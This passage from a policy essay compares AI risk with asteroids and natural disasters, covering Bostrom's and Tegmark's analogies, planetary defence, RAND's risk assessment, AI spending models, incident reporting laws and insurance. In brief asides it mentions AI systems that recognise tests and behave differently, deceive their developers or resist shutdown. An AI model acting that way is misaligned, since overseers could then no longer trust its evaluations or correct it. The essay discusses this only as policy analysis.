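But the result depends heavily on it. One reader rebuilt the model and asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy to make the future safer for later generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and no discount for waiting, the best launch date moves from eight months to 11 years away. People would still expect to live 1,008 years, down from 1,120.

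In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that the paper ignores consent. A heart patient chooses to have the operation and risks only their own life, whereas launching superintelligence would risk the lives of billions of people who had not agreed to it. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. He also doubts that ordinary people have the preferences the model assumes, since hardly anyone would accept a high chance of being killed within a few years in return for living to 1,000.

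Bostrom told his critics that someone can analyse the trade-offs without deciding who should make the choice. That is true of the arithmetic but less true of the comparison with surgery, because imagining a patient weighing up an operation makes it easy to forget that most of the people at risk from AI have no say in the decision.

We can see how much each comparison assumes by putting both into one formula. Let S be the value of the future without the risky event and B its value if the event turns out well. Taking the risk is worthwhile if

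(1 − x) × B > S, so x < 1 − S/B.

If an asteroid misses, people are no better off than before, so B equals S and no risk is worth taking. In Bostrom's model, B is 35 times S, so the limit is 97%. Someone who cares about all future generations might think that the future is already immensely valuable without superintelligence and would be only a tenth better with it. The limit is then 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. But it rises to 50% if humanity would otherwise have a 50% chance of destroying itself some other way, and safe superintelligence would remove that danger and change nothing else.

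The two comparisons therefore rest on different assumptions about B and S, made before anyone has looked at evidence about x. Calling AI an asteroid assumes that it brings no benefits, while calling it an operation assumes that humanity is terminally ill and that success would bring the cure. A surgeon can also tell the patient how many people have died during similar operations, but nobody has performed this operation before.

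It is a useful exercise to keep Bostrom's numbers and change the story. Suppose that an asteroid has a 20% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. If it misses, it will scatter a substance that lets everyone alive live for 1,400 years. We could easily deflect it, but we would then lose the substance. Letting it come gives a life expectancy of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years, compared with 40 if we push it away. (One of the excuses on Tegmark's list, taken from the film, is "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable".)

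Anyone who would choose the operation at these odds but deflect the asteroid needs to explain the difference. They might say that many people have not agreed to the gamble, that failure would leave no descendants, or that someone may find a safer way to obtain the substance. All three reasons also apply to AI. But anyone who wants to deflect the asteroid has to admit that billions of people who might have lived will then die of old age, and Bostrom is right that many arguments for stopping AI leave these people out.

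### Does the image make AI seem inevitable?

An asteroid is already on its way when people notice it, so someone who pictures AI as one may conclude that superintelligence will arrive on a fixed date and that people can influence only its effects. Philip Ball objected to this suggestion of inevitability.

Tegmark himself does not believe that superintelligence is inevitable. He puts that claim last on his list of excuses and replies that there is "no better guarantee of failure than not even trying". In the same passage he drops the asteroid and says that humanity is "racing toward a cliff" and can still slow down or change course. A cliff fits his view better because it is dangerous only to people who keep moving towards it. The asteroid conveys how large the danger is, but not who is responsible for it.

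It is harder to establish whether such images change what people think. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, called the essay one of its author's favourite pieces to send to people new to AI risk, because anyone can see that an asteroid with a 10% chance of killing humanity is bad. The post gives one enthusiast's impression and no evidence that readers changed their minds.

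In *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas reviewed the research, catalogued dozens of comparisons that people use for AI, and argued that they can influence which policies people consider. For example, people who see AI as a weapon will think of arms control, while people who see it as a consumer product will think of liability and recalls. This is plausible, but a catalogue of comparisons doesn't show how strongly they affect anyone.

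In the best-known experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011, *Metaphors We Think With*) gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city. When the report called crime a beast, 71% of readers proposed stronger law enforcement, compared with 54% when it called crime a virus. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments and found no such effect. Any effect of metaphors on opinions about policy is probably modest and depends on the details.

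An experiment on AI systems produced a less obvious result. Khadpe and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, described a chat assistant to different people with different metaphors. After using it, people judged it more favourably if the metaphor had suggested low competence, apparently because it then exceeded their expectations. (Humans were secretly operating the assistant in every case.)

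None of these experiments tested the asteroid image. But if expectations matter in the same way for danger, the image could eventually backfire. Someone who has learned to expect an impact may treat each quiet year as a sign that the danger has passed, and may not notice if people are gradually handing over decisions to AI and will be unable to take them back.

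## Can preparation for natural disasters guide AI policy?

AI policymakers could learn from the people who prepare for asteroids, although an asteroid may be a misleading analogy for AI. Planetary defence, the effort to find and deflect dangerous asteroids, is probably the best-organised programme against any natural hazard that could kill everyone.

### How planetary defence works

In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports that 874 of them, or 95%, have been found and about 50 remain. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of those larger than 140 metres by 2020. By August 2025 astronomers had found 11,373 of these, or 45%, and estimated that about 14,000 remained. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* estimates that reaching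 the 90% goal would take another 30 years at the current rate. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA will launch in September 2027 at the earliest, should reach it within ten years.

Missing the deadline has probably done little harm. Nugent and colleagues estimated that an asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once in 11,000 years, so the chance of one hitting during a 15-year delay is about 0.14%. A regulator who set out to test 90% of the most powerful AI systems could not take that long, because companies replace those systems within months.

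The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) says it issues a warning when an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. If the object is larger than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years, a group of space agencies called SMPAG starts planning a mission. Global Challenges Foundation's *Near-Earth asteroids* reports that 2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to trigger the warning to all UN member states, when its chance of impact was 1.3%.

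If the probabilities are accurate, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that only just cross the 1% threshold will miss Earth. Governments can tolerate that many false alarms because a warning mostly leads to more observations and some planning, and the observations usually show whether the asteroid will hit. A 1% threshold for AI would be useless unless everyone accepted the same method of calculating the probability. An AI alarm has to depend on something people can observe, such as what a system does in tests, but some systems can recognise a test and may behave differently in it.

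The last part of planetary defence is deflection. On 26 September 2022 NASA's 580 kg DART spacecraft hit the small asteroid Dimorphos at 6.1 km per second. Science News' *NASA’s DART mission successfully shoved an asteroid* reports that the team had agreed beforehand to count the mission as a success if it changed the time Dimorphos takes to circle its larger companion, Didymos, by at least 73 seconds. The change was 33 minutes. The spacecraft's own momentum should have accounted for only about 7 of those minutes, and most of the rest probably came from the push the asteroid received as debris flew off in the opposite direction.

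The European spacecraft Hera has now reached the impact site. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) describes a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos itself. It also reports that Dimorphos is tumbling and that hundreds of boulders are moving around it and its companion, Didymos. The impact deflected Dimorphos more than models had predicted, so engineers cannot yet say how far an impact would move a particular asteroid.

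DART also changed the speed at which the pair travels round the Sun, by 11.7 millionths of a metre per second, according to NASA. There are about 315 million seconds in ten years, so the simplest estimate of how far this would shift the pair in that time is

0.0000117 × 315,000,000 ≈ 3,700 metres.

The true shift would be about three times as large, because the time the pair takes to complete each orbit has also changed slightly. But the Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, so one DART would be nowhere near enough to save us from an asteroid as heavy as Didymos, which is about 800 metres across, even with ten years' notice. NASA has shown that the method works on a small asteroid, but The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that humanity had no deflection system ready for use.

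The Dimorphos deflection test was very informative because asteroids do not adapt to defenses, so engineers can use the result to plan for a similar asteroid fifty years from now. But a safeguard that stops one AI system may fail against the next, which could be more capable or could have read about the safeguard.

### How officials compare the hazards

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency, FEMA, to assess the gravest risks of the next 30 years. They asked for help from a research centre that RAND, a policy institute, runs for the department. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroids and comets, super-eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

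They could give frequencies for natural hazards. An object about 30 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, hits roughly once a century, and one about 3 km across, large enough for global devastation, once in 10 million years. Super-eruptions happen about once in 15,000 years. They gave no figure for AI, calling the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because it depends on what people decide and because there is little evidence. They also declined to rank the six dangers by probability, saying that the processes behind them differ so much that a ranking would "submerge more information than it would reveal". That is sensible, given that tables like Toby Ord's put a guess about AI beside a calculation about asteroids.

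Willis and colleagues also recommend thinking about AI in terms of net risk, which is what remains after allowing for the technology's benefits and for any precautions. Net risk matters much less for asteroids and eruptions, which have no benefits to give up.

The assessment lists measures against each danger, from prevention to recovery. It found no credible way to prevent a super-eruption, so officials are left with warnings, evacuations and some untested ideas for protecting the climate. Nearly all the measures for AI come before a catastrophe or early in one. They include building safer systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, and keeping the ability to undo a change that goes wrong. The entry for AI under response and recovery is "not applicable", because nobody knows what form the catastrophe would take.

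"Not applicable" fairly describes only the cases in which nobody could regain control. Willis and colleagues themselves think AI is dangerous largely because it could make pandemics, nuclear war and other known dangers worse, and they list many ways to recover from those. A city without electricity needs clean water whether a solar storm or an AI-assisted hacker cut the power.

They are also inconsistent about the trend. The text says that the change in AI risk over the next decade is too uncertain to judge with confidence, but a table lists the risk as increasing. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* concludes that AI is probably a greater danger than super-eruptions, pandemics or solar flares. An official could accept both that conclusion and RAND's refusal to put a number on it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, is more recent but covers only AI.

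### Does the spending argument work?

Some economists have tried to calculate how much governments should spend on reducing AI risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP), mostly because people stayed at home, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount and uses the pandemic mainly to suggest a method.

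US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head, about $85,000. In the model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the risk that remains, V is the value of a person's future life measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious guesses of 1% for δ, 180 for V and 0.01 for η, the answer is about 1.8%.

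The full model assumes a single risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. In the main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones places no value on future generations except where stated.

| Assumptions | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
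| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Future generations count to a modest extent | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% a year is usually justified.

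However, the March 2025 draft's main result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person

0.158 × $85,000 × 10 ≈ $134,000.

In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, and removing the whole 1% would be worth $100,000. The draft appears to count ten years of spending as one. If we count all ten, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. On the same assumptions about how much spending reduces risk, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over the decade is above about 2.5%, or if we count future generations.

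Small budgets may still be worthwhile. In the model, the first billion dollars removes risk at much the same rate as the next, but researchers would probably do the cheapest and most useful work first. A $300 million programme costs about 90 cents per American. With a life valued at $10 million, it is worth funding if it lowers each American's risk of death by at least 1 in 11 million.

So the crucial number is how far the money lowers the risk. Take a programme that costs 1% of GDP for ten years, or $8,500 per person. Its value to each person is

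$10 million × the risk × the share of the risk it removes.

If the risk is 1% and the programme removes a fifth of it, the programme is worth $20,000 and is a bargain. If it removes only a fiftieth, it is worth $2,000. If the risk is 10% but the programme removes only 1 part in 200, it is worth $5,000, still not enough to justify its cost. A danger that is ten times as likely can therefore justify less spending if nobody knows what to do about it. A programme could even have a negative value if research that begins as safety work helps companies build dangerous systems sooner.

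*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid AI risk, even if the danger is as low as Yann LeCun estimates. But that figure assumes the spending would remove the risk completely, which no available measure can do. The paper also concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", which doesn't follow without evidence of what an additional dollar would achieve.

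Comparing budgets has the same weakness. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), describes a funding gap of more than three orders of magnitude, or more than a thousandfold. The post relies on Jones and puts the right amount for the United States to spend at between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion a year.

Others set AI budgets beside what governments spend on asteroids. In NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), the request for planetary defence was $304 million, of which $266 million was for NEO Surveyor. Ord's figures make AI 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids. If spending had to match the danger, AI safety should receive

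$304 million × 100,000 ≈ $30 trillion a year,

or roughly everything the United States produces. Nobody proposes that, and the sum shows that spending in proportion to danger is a bad rule.

The asteroid budget is also a poor benchmark because it can change sharply from one year to the next. NASA's plan had it rising to $346 million in 2027 and dropping to $81 million in 2028, once engineers had finished the telescope. Measured against that budget, AI safety would appear four times better funded within a year, though neither danger had changed. Congress can justify the telescope because astronomers can estimate roughly how many more asteroids it will find. An AI programme needs a similar estimate of its results, and its most useful measures may require little government spending, as with a law that makes companies test their models.

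### Scales, reports and drills

Astronomers describe a threatening asteroid with the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the energy it would release. At its peak, 2024 YR4 reached 3, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which compares an asteroid with the background risk from all asteroids of that size or larger. It is the logarithm, to base 10, of

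p / (f × t),

where p is the probability of this impact, t is the number of years until it might happen, and f is how many such impacts happen per year on average. An asteroid with a 1% chance of hitting in ten years' time, of a size that hits once in 1,000 years, scores the logarithm of 0.01/(0.001 × 10), which is 0. It is as worrying as everything else of its size put together over those ten years.

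Neither scale would work for AI, because p is disputed and f does not exist. Even for asteroids, *Asteroid Impact Threat* reports, participants in a workshop on warnings wanted a new scale without probabilities. A scale of that kind would be easier to adapt to AI. Seismologists have long graded earthquakes by the damage people observe, and officials could similarly grade AI incidents by how many people they hurt, how much they cost and how long it took to stop the system. This would help the public compare incidents, but it wouldn't forecast the next one, and an incident in which a system deceived its developers without hurting anyone might get a misleadingly low grade.

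Incidents can be graded only if somebody reports them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

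Nobody can hide an earthquake, because seismometers in other countries record it too. An AI incident may leave traces only on the developer's own computers, and the developer first decides whether it meets the legal definition of a critical incident. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, meets that definition only if it leads to death or injury, so a company need not report a theft before it has hurt anyone, when a warning would be most useful. The law does cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer before anyone is harmed. To work as well as earthquake monitoring, AI reporting would need to cover more near misses, as the US nuclear regulator's rules do, and have inspectors or whistleblowers who could find what companies leave out.

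Drills are easier for AI policy to adopt. In a 2023 asteroid exercise, IAWN issued a mock notification about an object that threatened hundreds of thousands to millions of people in Africa and that radar could not reach until 2036. The *TTX5 reference sheet*, a handout for another exercise, tells players that nobody has demonstrated two of the methods they might choose, pushing the asteroid with an ion beam and setting off a nuclear explosive beside it. The 2022 US law also calls for a national exercise to test the government's plans for catastrophes.

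A drill needs a believable scenario and people who know what they are allowed to do. For AI the scenario is partly guesswork, but officials can still use a drill to find out who has the legal power to shut down a data centre and whether the company can be reached at night. Those answers would be useful in many emergencies. A successful drill can't show that the shutdown would work on a system trying to avoid it, because the organisers have to invent the system's behaviour.

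### Resilience and insurance

Stockpiles are attractive because they can be useful even when nobody knows which disaster is coming. Food reserves would help after an asteroid impact, a super-eruption or a nuclear war, all of which could darken the sky and ruin harvests. Willis and colleagues use solar storms as an example. High-voltage transformers take a long time to make, so a country with spares could restore electricity sooner after a storm. The spares would also help if hackers used AI to destroy transformers, and small local grids would limit the damage in both cases.

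Recovery plans usually assume that the disaster ends, as when volcanic ash stops falling and people start to clear it away. But an attacker can destroy spare transformers after engineers install them, or attack the warehouse that stores them first. A reserve large enough for one disaster may therefore be too small for repeated attacks, and governments would have to fix the weakness that the attacker exploited as well as repair the damage.

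Stockpiles help even less against a gradual loss of human influence, which has no single day of disaster. The closest equivalent would be to preserve abilities instead of goods. A hospital could keep its doctors able to work without an AI system, and a government could keep officials who understand the decisions delegated to AI. Both measures cost money every year and look wasteful as long as the AI works well, so competition will tend to push institutions to cut them.

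Insurers rely on catastrophe models to set premiums and reserves for natural disasters. These models simulate thousands of years of hurricanes or earthquakes and estimate the damage each would do to the buildings an insurer covers. This method requires a hazard that modellers can simulate, records of past losses, and losses that don't all arrive together. For example, a company that insures houses in Florida and Japan is unlikely to pay for a hurricane and an earthquake in the same week.

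AI fails the last condition badly, since many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $100 million in a year through an AI failure. It should expect to pay

1,000 × 0.01 × $100 million = $1 billion a year.

If the failures are independent, claims are very unlikely to exceed $2 billion in a year, and the insurer can hold reserves to match. If all the firms rely on one model with a hidden flaw, the expected cost is still $1 billion, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, which would bankrupt most insurers. Halstead and Righetti considered a loss of roughly that size the worst plausible case for a computer worm.

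Insurance could nevertheless reduce the hazard itself for AI, which it cannot do for natural disasters. An insurer that charges careless AI developers higher premiums gives them a reason to make their products safer. This works only for losses small enough for somebody to pay. Extinction would leave no one to make a claim, so no premium will ever include it. A company also cannot lose more than its own value, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times that value or a thousand times.

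### A hazard with a maker

All of these methods except deflection leave the source of the danger alone. Disaster officials can't regulate volcanoes, asteroids or earthquakes, so they regulate the people in harm's way, through building codes and limits on where they may live. AI has makers, and governments can tell them to test a system, change it or not release it.

Earthquakes in Oklahoma became far more frequent after about 2009, mainly because oil and gas companies were pumping waste water deep underground. Stronger buildings would have helped, as they do in any earthquake zone. But because people were causing these earthquakes, regulators had the better option of ordering the companies to pump less. After they did, the earthquakes became much rarer.

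Suppose that a new AI model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. The government could spend $50 million on emergency services that would halve the damage. The total expected cost would then be

$50 million + $50 million = $100 million,

which is no better than doing nothing. If the developer could remove four-fifths of the risk with $10 million of extra testing, the total would be

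$10 million + $20 million = $30 million.

Without regulation, an AI developer may skip testing because most of the damage would fall on other people. A law that required testing, or made the developer pay for the damage, would correct this. Disaster planning alone would make taxpayers pay and leave the developer's incentives unchanged.

Preparing for AI disasters could make them more likely. A relief fund does not make a volcano erupt more often, but a company may take more risks if it expects the public to pay for the consequences, as banks have done when they expected a rescue. Spending on resilience therefore needs to go together with rules about who is liable.

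Regulating the maker also has problems. A regulator has to know enough to judge the tests, and strict rules in one country may send the work to another or deprive people of the benefits that RAND's idea of net risk is meant to protect. Regulation also comes too late for models that people have already downloaded. For those, and for systems that foreign governments build in secret, a country may only be able to watch, prepare and recover, as it does with natural disasters.

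So far, the American state laws mostly require developers to disclose information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make them publish how they manage serious risks and report what goes wrong, but do not set a level of risk above which a company must stop. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike a volcanologist, who cannot stop an eruption, an auditor who finds a serious danger in an AI system can help prevent the harm, provided that somebody has the power to act on the audit before the company releases the system.
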